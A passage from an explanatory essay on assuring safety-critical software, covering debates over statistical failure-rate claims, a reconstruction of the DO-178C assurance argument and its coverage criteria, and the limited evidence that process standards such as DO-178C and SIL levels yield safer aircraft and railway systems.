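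The other side argues that the randomness comes from the inputs. Like the pump that had the wrong limit for one drug, the program treats a given input the same way every time, but nobody knows which input will come next. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore define the probability of failure as the chance that the program gets an input wrong when that input is drawn from the mixture it meets in use. Tudor (2015) had rejected this in a message to a mailing list, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, writing that software "either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't". That is true of any single input, but a hospital can't work out from it how often to expect failures.

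Ladkin (2022) then examines each example in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with the same chance of success each time, like tosses of one coin. In the counter example, the runs are not independent, because each one leaves the counter higher for the next. Developers of critical software usually avoid this by resetting the memory before each run, so the counter never gets near its limit. In the leap-day example, the date is an input, and the test covered no date like the one that caused the failure. In their 2022 letter, Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook sampling mistake.

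These replies are statistically correct, but they depend on the engineers knowing what the inputs are. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves describe engineers who did not. A developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals and that it had tried to avoid this. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. No number of hours logged with a clear GPS signal would have revealed the dependence.

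The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Daniels and Tudor accept that the constant-chance assumption may hold for a simple interlock that keeps no memory between uses. Littlewood and Strigini defend it for reactor protection systems, where a year may pass between demands. It would probably hold for the pump's limiter too, if the limiter reset before every infusion. Ladkin agrees that nobody may simply look up a number in Annex D and apply it to their software, though consultants report that clients often want to.

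Anyone who wants to rely on operating hours must show, by Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions, that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones, that the software starts from a known state, and that someone noticed every failure. They consider a client who has logs of 100 million clean hours for an operating system and wants to use it for a SIL 3 function. An operating system keeps its memory from start-up to shutdown, so the whole stream of inputs in that period counts as a single trial, and the same stream will hardly ever occur twice. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) concludes that this kind of evaluation looks close to infeasible, and notes that Annex D specifically recommends its own approach for operating systems.

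If Daniels and Tudor are right, operating hours should carry little weight for most software, and makers should rely on disciplined development and on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a program against its specification. Ladkin and Littlewood would accept operating hours as support for a claim of a modest failure rate when the function is simple and the records are good. Their position seems better because it uses the evidence when the assumptions hold. On either view, a maker has no way to demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours before the system enters service.

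Daniels and Tudor think aviation has solved this in practice, because airliners with software built to DO-178B and DO-178C have a good accident record. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is also a statistical argument, and a loosely stated one. Completing it would require showing that most of these systems achieved the target, and that they did so because their developers followed the guidance.

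### What a regulator can check instead

A regulator who must decide before the first flight has no operating record to judge by. Littlewood and Strigini report that the aviation authorities of their day kept the demand for a very low failure probability but, since nobody could prove that software met it, certified software on the basis of good practice and documentation. DO-178C still does not assign failure rates to software.

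*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, gives a general account of the same choice in other fields. A regulator can step in when a company plans, when it acts, or when the results appear. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a limit on emissions, and leave the method to the company. They work when the regulator can measure the result at a tolerable cost. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or methods, such as the safety valve on a steam boiler, and suit industries where the same solution works for everyone. Where results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one solution, Coglianese and Lazer see a role for management-based rules, which require each company to analyse its own hazards, plan how to control them and keep records. Food safety is one of their main examples.

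Critical software fits the last description fairly well. A crash is easy to see, but the regulator needs to know how often crashes happen, and a rate of one in a billion hours cannot be observed for decades. Software also varies too much for a regulator to prescribe one design. The resulting standards combine two kinds of rule. They require developers to plan and keep records, as a management-based rule does, but IEC 61508 also recommends specific development methods for each safety integrity level, which is closer to a technology-based rule.

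*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that developers can quantify the reliability of some software but probably not all of it, so standards are unlikely to make quantification an explicit objective. A regulator could still require it where it is possible. Without such a requirement, a developer who could measure a failure rate does not have to, and one who merely follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk. Ladkin and Littlewood find a similar oddity in IEC 61508, which gives a safety function a numerical reliability target. The software inherits a share of that target, but developers have to use the recommended methods rather than demonstrate that the software meets its share.

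### The price of an auditable claim

An auditor who checks the pump maker's process before the pump ships can pick a requirement at random and ask who reviewed it, which test covers it, and what happened to any faults the test found. If no one reviewed the requirement, the auditor can refuse approval before any patient is at risk.

But the auditor has only established a fact about the developers, and the pump may still overdose patients. Habli and colleagues trace this gap between process and outcome to two kinds of uncertainty, which are chance in the world, measured by a failure rate, and our limited knowledge of whether the developers implemented the limiter properly. Habli and colleagues argue that someone has to justify the step from one to the other, and that a standard that only prescribes a process omits that justification.

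A good record for a process would give some confidence that following it achieves the outcome, but that confidence grows slowly. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has met its target in all n past projects. Someone who began with no opinion about the method should put the chance of success next time at (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes that is 11/12, so the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. When the target is a very low failure rate, even the ten successes are hypothetical, because each system would need billions of hours of operation before anyone could count it as a success.

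Requiring a process instead of an outcome can also rule out good products. Ladkin has a colleague whose company makes software-based sensors for chemical plants and other industrial processes. The software has not caused a sensor to fail in decades, but the company designed the sensors before IEC 61508 existed. As Ladkin reads it, the standard does not allow the company to use that software in a new safety-critical application. The company would have to rewrite it using the approved process, replacing a program that has worked well for decades with one that has almost no service record.

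## What does compliance with DO-178C actually assert?

A supplier who advertises flight software as "developed to DO-178C Level A" is making a process-compliance claim, but many readers will take it to mean that the software is safe. Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that people often argue implicitly that software is fit for safety-critical use because it conforms to a suitable standard. DO-178C itself contains almost none of the reasoning that would connect conformance with fitness for use. In Explicate '78, a NASA project that began in 2012, Holloway and Graydon worked out what that reasoning would have to be.

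### Levels and objectives

RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publish DO-178C jointly. The first version appeared in 1982, and a complete rewrite, DO-178B, introduced the present five levels in 1992. A joint committee worked on DO-178C from 2005 to 2011 and was told to keep it compatible with DO-178B where possible, so the two differ little in substance. Companies may propose another route to approval. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aviation software, quotes a circular in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls DO-178C an "acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the regulations.

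Safety assessors assign the software a level before the developers start to apply DO-178C. The level reflects the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on the aircraft: catastrophic at Level A, hazardous at B, major at C, minor at D and no effect at E. The assessors have to consider functions that stop working, do their job wrongly or do something nobody intended, all of which Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) counts as failures.

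The number of objectives falls from 71 at Level A to 26 at Level D. Typical objectives are that the executable code complies with the high-level requirements and that the developers have set up a way to report problems. The developers show that they have met the objectives by producing "data items". DO-178C lists 22 kinds, including plans, test results, problem reports and the code itself.

### The argument for Level D

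Holloway and Graydon started with Level D because it has the fewest objectives. They set three rules: to use DO-178C's own words wherever they could, to guess as little as possible, and to finish writing out the argument before judging it. The rules were sensible because it is easy to reconstruct the argument one hopes to find.

Suppose an aircraft has a program that warns the crew when the cargo hold is too cold for live animals. The aircraft's designers set a system requirement that the program warn the crew whenever any part of the hold falls below 5°C. The software team turns this into a more detailed requirement, called a high-level requirement: the program must switch on a cockpit light when either the front or the rear sensor reads below 5°C.

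The conclusion of the Level D argument is that the software does what it is meant to do, and is acceptably safe for software of that level. DO-178C does not define an acceptable level of safety. The airworthiness regulations do, and Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, notes that different parts of them apply to airliners and to small commuter aeroplanes. The conclusion has two premises:

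- The high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements that the aircraft's designers have given to the software.
- The executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.

A refinement is a more detailed version that still does everything the original called for. If the middle of the hold gets colder than either end, the requirement about the two sensors is a bad refinement, because the program could follow it perfectly while the animals in the middle got too cold and the light stayed off. If the requirement is right but the programmer confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit, the bad refinement is the code.

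Three objectives support the premise about requirements. The high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, and be traceable to the specific system requirements they come from. The evidence for all three comes from reviews and analyses of the requirements, and is recorded in a data item called Software Verification Results. DO-178C does not define "accurate", so Holloway and Graydon had to add an assumption that everyone involved has agreed on a definition.

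The premise about the code has five objectives under it:

- The code complies with the high-level requirements.
- It is robust, which means that it copes with abnormal inputs, such as a broken sensor that reports −200°C.
- It is compatible with the computer it will run on.
- If several programs share that computer, the partitions between them hold.
- Any file of settings that the program reads is correct and complete.

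Holloway and Graydon call the warrant that links these premises to the conclusion an argument by correctness. It assumes that the requirements given to the software are valid and sufficient for an acceptable level of safety. If they are, software that meets all of them is safe enough.

The software team may also add requirements of its own. Suppose the team decides that the program should ignore any cold reading that lasts less than a minute, so that the light doesn't come on whenever someone opens the cargo door. This rule doesn't come from any system requirement, and it delays every genuine warning by a minute. DO-178C calls such additions "derived requirements", a confusing name because they aren't derived from any requirement above them. One objective is for the developers to pass derived requirements back to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Without this step, the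 safety assessors would be judging a different set of requirements from the one the programmers used, and the assumption that the requirements are sufficient would be hard to defend.

### What the process objectives are for

DO-178C also has objectives for planning, version control and quality assurance, which none of the premises so far covers. Holloway and Graydon put these objectives in a separate confidence argument, whose conclusion is that the evidence justifies believing that the developers have shown the software to be correct.

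At Level D, the confidence argument has five premises: the developers planned adequately, checked their own verification, managed their versions and changes, had adequate quality assurance, and dealt properly with the regulator. At this level, checking the verification means making sure that the tests cover every high-level requirement.

Some of this clearly bears on the main argument. If the developers do not label the versions of the code, nobody can tell whether the test results belong to the version on the aircraft. If they do not record which compiler version they used, they may be unable to recreate the code they tested, since a different version can produce slightly different code. Without a procedure for reporting problems, someone may find a fault that never gets fixed.

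Holloway sorted all the objectives by asking what would follow if one were not met. If the code does not comply with its requirements, the software cannot be correct, so that objective belongs in the main argument. If the tests never ran some statement in the program, the software might still be correct, but there would be less reason to think so. The objective of running every statement therefore belongs in the confidence argument. Holloway counted other objectives as context because they only provide background for the argument, for example by requiring the developers to define their activities.

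| Level | Objectives | Main argument | Confidence argument | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 21 | 36 | 14 |
| B | 69 | 20 | 35 | 14 |
| C | 63 | 18 | 31 | 14 |
| D | 26 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

This was a preliminary count from 2013, and Holloway expected it to change. Its total for Level C also seems to be one too high, since Level B has 69 objectives and the final report lists seven that it adds to Level C, which leaves 62. In the final version, the main argument has eight objectives at Level D, 11 at Level C and 17 at both B and A. So about three quarters of the Level A objectives are either reasons to trust the evidence or background to the argument.

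### What Levels C, B and A add

At Level C, the high-level requirements must also be verifiable and conform to the team's written standards, and their algorithms must be accurate. The larger change is that developers must document the steps between the high-level requirements and the code. They write low-level requirements, define the software architecture, and check each step against the one before.

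Holloway and Graydon first put the low-level requirements in the main argument, then moved them to the confidence argument with the agreement of several experts on DO-178C. That seems right, because a program can do everything the high-level requirements call for even if a document in between contains a mistake. But the change shows that the reconstruction involved some choices, and Holloway and Graydon do not present it as the only possible one.

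Level B adds six objectives about whether the requirements, design and code can be verified and will suit the target computer. It also requires independence for a dozen of the Level C checks, which means that someone other than the person who produced the work must do them.

Level A adds two objectives and more independent checks to Level B. These additions all belong to the confidence argument, and the main argument stays the same. The product claims for Level A software are therefore the same as for Level B software, but the developers have to give stronger reasons for believing them.

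One of the two new objectives requires the developers to verify any code in the finished program that they cannot trace to the source code. The other concerns how thoroughly the tests have exercised the program, and it gets stricter from level to level. For example, suppose the main line of the cargo hold program reads "if the front sensor is below 5°C or the rear sensor is below 5°C, switch on the light."

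- Level C requires statement coverage, which means that the tests have run every statement. One test with a cold front sensor does that.
- Level B requires decision coverage, so each decision must also have come out both ways. The team adds a test in which both sensors are warm. A program that ignored the rear sensor would still pass both tests.
- Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so the team needs a third test in which only the rear sensor is cold.

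Trying every combination would take four tests here, so MC/DC saves only one. For a decision with ten conditions, trying every combination would take 1,024 tests, while MC/DC may need as few as 11.

Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, objects to the term "MC/DC testing". The tests have to come from the requirements, and the coverage analysis only measures how much of the code those tests reached. A careful tester would have tried a cold rear sensor without the analysis, because the requirement mentions it. The analysis helps when the tester was careless, or when the program contains something that no requirement called for, such as a leftover switch that turns the warning off. Level D does not require this analysis, so such a switch could easily go unnoticed at that level.

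### Is DO-178C a process standard?

An earlier assurance case based on the standard was very different. *Structured Assurance Cases* (Ankrum and Kromholz, 2005), written for the American non-profit research organisation MITRE Corporation, mapped DO-178B and two other standards into assurance cases. According to Holloway and Graydon, the top claim for DO-178B was that "DO-178B Software Considerations are taken into account". The claims under it followed the chapters of the standard. One, for example, was that the developers had carried out the software development process as planned.

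MITRE's top claim is a process-compliance claim, and it could be true of software that makes an aircraft crash. An auditor could check it, but the case includes no argument that software developed to DO-178B is safe. Holloway and Graydon supplied that argument and, in doing so, showed what it depends on. Their version is more useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the software, though it involves more interpretation.

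Surprisingly, the argument also omits almost all of the activities that DO-178C describes in detail. This is because a sentence near the beginning of the standard lets a company "adopt alternative activities to those described in this document", if the regulator approves. The activities are therefore suggestions, and only the objectives are binding. Developers may also choose their own overall way of working, as long as they define the conditions for moving from one stage to the next and keep to them.

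DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C for formal methods, shows how little the argument depends on the method. Holloway and Graydon found that the same three objectives for Level D high-level requirements apply with or without the supplement. The main change is that the argument now includes reasons why a mathematical notation makes these objectives easier to meet, such as its precision and lack of ambiguity.

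DO-178C is therefore only partly a "process standard". Many of its objectives are about planning, records and independent checks, and the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists the annex that tabulates all the objectives as "Process objectives and outputs by software level". But DO-178C does not require developers to use a particular method, and the objectives in the main argument concern the requirements and the code. IEC 61508 fits the label better because it recommends specific techniques for each integrity level.

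### When correct software is safe

Software can be correct but unsafe. If the aircraft's designers had chosen 5°C without asking which animals would travel in the cargo hold, the program would still be correct. Holloway and Graydon point out that the argument infers safety from premises that are only about correctness, which is not justified in general. They accept this inference for DO-178C because aviation has a separate process for assessing the safety of the whole system. Holloway agrees with critics who say that DO-178C is not a safety standard, since its committee deliberately left out safety analysis. Other guidelines cover that work, including ARP4754B, which Alvery (2025) describes as the system-level process that leads into DO-178C.

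The argument works only if the safety process assigns the software the right level. If the assessors wrongly assign Level D to software that could bring down the aircraft, the developers can meet every applicable objective and still be more likely to leave in a critical error than they would at Level A. Wrongly assigning Level A to harmless software wastes the company's money.

The other is the system requirements. If these leave out a known hazard, or call for something dangerous, a team that follows DO-178C well will implement the mistake correctly, as happened in several accidents that Daniels and Tudor list. Holloway and Graydon think that people who work on aircraft software understand this, but that people elsewhere may not. They warn that DO-178C alone would not be enough in an industry where programmers normally write their own requirements. They also ask whether the separation can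 last in aviation as more of an aircraft's functions move into software.

DO-178C lists completeness among six qualities that every data item should have, but no objective directly requires developers to show that the high-level requirements are complete. Holloway and Graydon therefore had to record their completeness as an assumption. They suspect that only some of the FAA's assessors demand such a demonstration, which could explain why companies report needing such different amounts of work to gain approval. Coverage analysis cannot detect a requirement that nobody wrote, although it can find code that has no requirement.

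### Objectives without reasons

Holloway and Graydon looked for the warrant behind each group of objectives and often found none. For example, neither DO-178C nor its companion document, DO-248C, explains why compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability are enough for high-level requirements at Level D. Their rules did not allow guessing, so they wrote only the trivial warrant that showing these properties is sufficient for Level D.

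DO-248C has a rationale section, but it covers only what is specific to aircraft certification and refers readers to the general literature for everything else. It says the committee "deemed satisfactory" the coverage requirement for Level C and considered the one for Level B sufficient for the greater hazard. It gives a real explanation only for MC/DC. The committee wanted Level A developers to explore all the logic in their code, but trying every combination was impractical. It chose a technique that was derived from hardware logic testing and that three aircraft programmes had already applied to software.

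The committee had tried but failed to write a full rationale. According to Holloway and Graydon, its members generally agreed that nearly all of the objectives were necessary, but they agreed on little about why, and on even less about why an objective should apply at one level and not at another. Holloway and Graydon think that if they had supplied their own reasons, every reader would have disputed some of them, and the project would probably have ended at its first outside review.

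Experienced engineers are often right about what works without knowing why. The missing reasons matter most when something changes. A company that wants to replace one of the checks has to persuade the regulator that the new one is as good, which is hard to judge if nobody has written down what the old one was for. Holloway and Graydon suspect that the lack of recorded reasons is also why different assessors treat applicants differently.

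Their own verdict on the argument is cautious. They find the main argument reasonable in the abstract, but could not say the same of the parts below it. If three objectives are enough to show that the requirements are a good refinement at Level D, why does Level C need three more? They think the answer depends on the contents of the actual documents and on how much confidence the particular use calls for. They see some wisdom here in the FAA's long-standing practice of approving software only as part of a specific product. (The FAA has also drawn on their work for a possible alternative to DO-178C, called the Overarching Properties.)

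### Level A is not a failure rate

DO-178C states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor). Safety assessors therefore cannot use the level as they would use a hardware failure rate. When they calculate how likely an aircraft is to lose its flight controls, they can include a rate for each sensor and power supply, but DO-178C does not give them one for the software.

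The standard mentions models that predict software reliability from measurements made during development, such as how fast the team finds defects. It gives no guidance on them because the committee did not think the methods available at the time produced trustworthy results.

Despite the warning, it is easy to find the levels listed next to numbers. The table of levels in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, for example, has a column headed "Failure rate". Such numbers come from regulators' targets for whole systems, which limit how often a system may fail and are stricter for failures with worse effects. A reader who skips the surrounding text could easily conclude that Level A software has been shown to fail less than once in a billion hours, which testing before service could not establish.

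### What a reader may conclude from "Level A"

Suppose the supplier's claim is true, and its developers did meet every Level A objective. A reader can then conclude that:

- somebody judged that a failure of this software could be catastrophic for the aircraft;
- the developers traced the requirements down to the code, and their tests met the MC/DC criterion;
- people other than the authors made many of the checks, and there are records that an auditor can inspect.

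If those people did the work well, the claim of compliance is a good reason to believe that the program does what its requirements call for. It is a better reason than the same claim about Level C software would be, though DO-178C provides no way to measure how much better.

A claim of compliance with DO-178C does not show that the software's requirements were right or that they covered every hazard. The reader needs the safety assessment of the aircraft the software was written for to judge that. The claim also does not show that the software would be safe in a different aircraft, where the hazards and the necessary requirements may differ. If the supplier is selling a component by itself, the claim does not mean that the FAA has approved it.

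A higher software level would not have helped the animals in the cargo hold if the designers had chosen the wrong temperature. Tropical birds might need a warning at 15°C. Developing the program to Level A would only have made it more certain that the light stayed off until the hold cooled to 5°C.

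## Do systems built by an approved process turn out safer?

DO-178C assigns no failure rate to its levels, but the Level A label would still be valuable if Level A software failed less often in practice than other software. Airliners have flown with software developed to DO-178B, and later DO-178C, for some three decades, which should be long enough to tell, but Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, knew of no public data on the defect rate of Level A software, on how the five levels differ, or on what any single objective contributes. Airliners have an excellent safety record, but nobody has shown how much of it is due to the guidance. The best-known study that seems to count against the guidance is also weaker evidence than it appears to be.

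### The record in the air

In a carefully worded claim, Daniels and Tudor report that by 2022, after nearly 30 years, nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to DO-178B or DO-178C software failing to implement its requirements correctly. There were then 27,012 commercial jets in service, up from about 22,000 when Daniels made the same point in 2014.

That is good enough to support an outcome claim. As a rough guess, 20,000 jets flew 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, or 1.2 billion hours in total. If there were no such losses, the formula for clean test hours gives 95% confidence that the loss rate was below 2.5 per billion hours. But this figure is an average over many programs and versions, so it is weak evidence about the next program or version.

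It also leaves open what caused the good record. There is no comparison fleet of airliners whose software developers ignored the guidance. Graydon and Holloway point out that developers' care and attention might produce both compliance and safety. Several people at a workshop they organised in 2014 thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Nobody has measured the correlation between compliance and safety, which would be hard because the standards have changed over the years and some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others.

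Airliners also have other protections: backup equipment, a separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft, and pilots. Daniels worries that the industry has relied less on its automation than it supposed. When a unit that supplies air and motion data failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth, the aircraft pitched about, but the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. The flight does not count against the safety record because the aircraft survived. Daniels cites two fatal crashes, Colgan Air 3407 and Air France 447, as signs that crews are getting worse at coping when automation fails. If that is right, the record could worsen even if the software stayed as good as it is now.

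Daniels notes that companies wanting to save money argue that some of the objectives are unnecessary, and warns that if nobody knows why the guidance works, they might drop the part that matters. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it applies to useless objectives as much as to useful ones.

### Signalling on the railways

Railways have a similar record. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short estimated how long signalling and train control equipment built to SIL 4 had run without causing an accident. The SIL 4 target is one to ten unsafe failures per billion hours.

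Short took the numbers of installed units mostly from manufacturers' data sheets and assumed that each product had been installed at a steady rate. On-board train control units contributed 300 million hours, and four makes of interlocking, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes, contributed 410 million. In those 710 million hours, no unsafe failure of the equipment had caused an accident. Short calculated the rate as if there had been one such accident, which gives 1.4 per billion hours. The 95% upper bound would be about 4.2.

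Both figures fall inside the SIL 4 band, but the band applies to unsafe failures, and most of those do not lead to accidents. For example, a signal can wrongly show green when no train is near. Short knew of two or three unsafe failures from first-hand accounts, one of which happened during testing before the system went into use. Suppliers and railways keep records of such failures but rarely publish them, and an intermittent fault may go unnoticed.

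Short's estimate is good evidence that this equipment is very safe. It is much weaker evidence for the SIL process, because Short counted only SIL 4 systems, which are easier to identify, and SIL 2 equipment may do just as well. Some of the interlockings are also older than the European standards. Short replies that the standards were based on what good engineers were already doing, and that some of those engineers helped to write them. This is plausible, but it means that engineers achieved part of the safety record before there was a standard to comply with.

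Similar studies are scarce. Short mentions one by Shooman, who analysed US aviation databases and found signs that software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe fails less than once per ten million hours. As Short describes it, the study did not compare this software with less critical software.

### Do higher levels mean fewer faults?

Critics of the standards have mostly complained about the lack of evidence that they work. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) reported that they knew of more than 250 standards relevant to software engineering. They searched the literature, made a few studies of companies' own standards, and found no evidence that any existing standard was effective, meaning that its proper use improves the resulting software at a reasonable cost. They were more concerned that most standards are too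 imprecise for anyone to test whether they are effective.

Fenton and Neil also object that software standards contain almost nothing about the product. They accept that process standards have worked in car manufacturing, where a factory makes the same well-understood thing repeatedly. Inspectors can measure the cars to learn whether the process is good. But a software team writes each program once, and the next may be quite different.

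Felix Redmill made a related argument about IEC 61508 in 2000. In a passage that Habli and colleagues quote, he says that the processes for each SIL are "the result of value judgements" about what would support a reasonable claim to have met that level. Redmill is right that developers can therefore follow the processes carefully and still miss the level. But the judgements came from experienced engineers and could well be correct, so his argument is a reason to collect data, but not a basis for predicting the results.

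In 2001, McDermid looked for data on whether risk varies with the level. Habli and colleagues quote McDermid's finding that the evidence did not support the assumption that the processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates. McDermid called the assumption "questionable" but acknowledged that the assessment was not conclusive.

### The C-130J study

The most direct comparison of two levels comes from the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. In the mid-1990s, analysts from Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems examined its software by static analysis, which means studying the code without running it. *Software Hazard and Safety Analysis* (McDermid, 2002) puts the amount at about 550,000 lines. The analysts found around 50 potentially safety-critical anomalies, which the developers removed in later builds.

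*Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) is a version of German and Mooney's *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (2001) for a wider audience. German reports that static analysis found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software, so the MC/DC coverage that only Level A requires seemed to have achieved nothing. German concluded only that static analysis finds things that even extensive testing misses.

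The differences between programming languages were large. German gives these rates, in anomalies per thousand lines of code:

| Language | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

SPARK is a restricted form of Ada that makes it easier to prove things about programs. The best results for C and Ada came from automatically generated code.

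The table is some evidence that the way people build software affects its quality, since choosing a language is part of the process. But a supplier who chooses SPARK may also be more careful in other ways. Suppliers did vary. In *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, Daniels (2014) recalls that the best C program had a lower defect rate than the average Ada program. Daniels also recalls that only one program was in SPARK.

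This variation makes the comparison between levels unreliable. The worst rate in the table is 125 times the SPARK rate, so a few more C programs in the Level A group could easily hide a benefit of Level A. German does not say how many programs were at each level, which languages they used, or what the two anomaly rates were. Levels A and B are also so similar that even a sound comparison of them would not show whether Level B is better than Level D, or than no standard at all.

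Daniels, who led one of the teams at Lloyd's Register, has a more serious objection. According to *Thorough Test Suite?* (Daniels, 2019), most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification when the analysts examined it. In another message, Daniels says the analysts were short of time and had been asked to start before the code was tested. If so, the study could not have measured what the testing achieved. The analysts also counted anomalies in about seven categories, from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents. Martyn Thomas, another member of the mailing list, wrote that German's article had "certainly misled me".

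Daniels was remembering work from more than 20 years earlier and runs a business in software safety. McDermid, moreover, describes all the code as developed to the requirements of DO-178B. The two accounts are compatible if the developers were following DO-178B but had not finished. One of German's own findings fits this explanation. German was surprised by how much dead code, which serves no purpose in the program, there was in Level A and Level B software. Dead code is what one would expect to find if the coverage analysis had not happened yet. (It is also what one would find if the developers had done it badly.)

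The approval process did keep the program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines off the aircraft. Daniels analysed the program personally and found that the code did not match the design and the design did not match the requirements. The supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had used a single contractor. A representative authorised to approve software for the FAA rejected the program, and Lockheed bought a replacement from another company.

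Counting anomalies is a poor way to measure safety. Only about 1% of the anomalies that German reported had safety implications. A standard could halve the dangerous ones and leave the total almost unchanged, or reduce the total by eliminating spelling errors without improving safety. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, add that safety-critical software should be so good that the final checks reveal no faults and no failures occur in use. Researchers would then have no faults or failures to count.

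### What would a proper test look like?

Graydon and Holloway think a researcher first has to decide what it means for a standard to "work", because people mean several things by it:

- It reduces the uncertainty about whether the software is correct or safe.
- It prevents, or catches, particular mistakes that have caused trouble before.
- It teaches developers good practice, or keeps incompetent ones out.
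- It gives regulators the leverage to demand a better design or refuse approval.

The rejected C-130J program would be a success in the last two senses even if following DO-178B made no difference to a good team's code. A safety case that cites compliance as a reason to trust the software needs the standard to succeed in the first sense. Graydon and Holloway say too little is known to claim that any standard does or does not work in that sense.

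The obvious test is to compare the failure rates of systems built to different levels. Suppose that Level B software fails once in 10 million hours and Level A software half as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 450 million operating hours at each level, which would include around 70 failures in all. Systems have run for that long, but the failure data are hard to get. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly explain in *Software Safety Arguments* that it is difficult to tell whether software failed in an accident, and that companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive. Even companies willing to share their data may keep incompatible records, since one may log every defect and another only those that its programmers miss in their first tests.

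Graydon and Holloway suggest a trusted broker that would collect companies' data and remove the names. They also want companies to lend engineers to experiments, as psychology departments do with students, because professionals may behave differently from the students researchers can easily recruit. Researchers can control for skill and programming language in an experiment, but they can't do so reliably with historical records.

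Daniels proposes a fairly cheap experiment in which one team verifies existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to Level D, while a second verifies it to Level C and then does the extra work for Levels B and A. The researchers then compare the defects found with the effort spent. This would finally give some numbers, but any difference between Levels C and D could be due to the teams, so several teams would have to work to each level. The experiment would also test only verification, not the planning and requirements work that DO-178B requires before anyone writes code.

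McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers it infeasible to show a correlation between standards and accidents, and would instead test whether each higher level removes more uncertainty than the one below. Expert reviewers could start by reading a standard and listing what could still be wrong after developers had met each level. If that looked promising, experiments with students and then company data could follow. McDermid expects that some standards would fail, such as the railway software standard EN 50128. This may be because, as Short describes, EN 50128 sets the same measures for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, and the same for SIL 1 as for SIL 2, so moving up a level sometimes doesn't change the work.

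Researchers have run experiments on single techniques. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 University of Warwick trial of three ways to find 48 errors planted in the requirements and designs of six car functions. One person reviewed the documents by hand, another used a commercial analysis tool, and a third used a tool based on formal methods. All three found all 48 errors. The formal tool, which Tudor's company makes, also found a 49th that nobody had planted, and was 60–80% faster. On this evidence, the choice of method made a large difference to speed but very little to how many errors were left, although planted errors may be easier to find than accidental ones.

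Graydon and Holloway think that evaluating techniques one at a time has limits, because the value of one may depend on which others the developers use. They expect that a convincing case for any standard would need several kinds of study, just as convincing software testing needs several kinds of test.

In February 2025, Derek Jones wrote on a system safety mailing list that people in the field believe that following a process leads to reliable code, and asked what the evidence was. Ladkin (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, answered that the evidence lies in the project histories of Praxis, a British company known for formal methods, and in the operating histories of aircraft equipment. Praxis regularly estimated the reliability its products had achieved. In Tokeneer, a project for the US National Security Agency, it tried to write an access-control system of about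 10,000 lines with no bugs, and Ladkin recalls that people later found two.

Two bugs in 10,000 lines is an impressive result, and better evidence than a committee's opinion. But the company that achieved it has unusual skills and chose to work this way. Its methods also prove facts about the code itself, so its success is no reason to expect the same from a company that only completes the steps of a standard. The aircraft half of Ladkin's answer is missing the same comparison as before. Jones's question is therefore still open for process standards in general, though it has a reasonable answer for some methods when experts use them.

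### Accidents in which the software worked

Daniels and Tudor's record leaves out accidents in which software implemented its requirements correctly and the requirements were unsafe. They describe several:

- An Airbus A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The software would not deploy the ground spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, until the struts of both main landing gears registered weight. This happened late, and two people died.
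- Another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo on 17 July 2007, and 199 people died. One thrust reverser was out of order, and the pilot pulled back only the lever for the other engine. The software required both levers to be at idle or in reverse before it would deploy all the devices that help the aircraft stop.
- Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. A program called MCAS was meant to push the nose down when it was too high. After a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow had failed, MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have.

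A thrust reverser that deploys in flight can bring down an aircraft, so it made sense to require a check that the wheels were on the ground. But the Warsaw requirement did not allow for a landing in which one side of the aircraft settled well before the other.

The A320 entered service in 1988, four years before DO-178B came out, so developers must have written its original software under earlier guidance. Warsaw is therefore not strictly a DO-178B case, but the same kind of accident could still happen with software developed under DO-178B.

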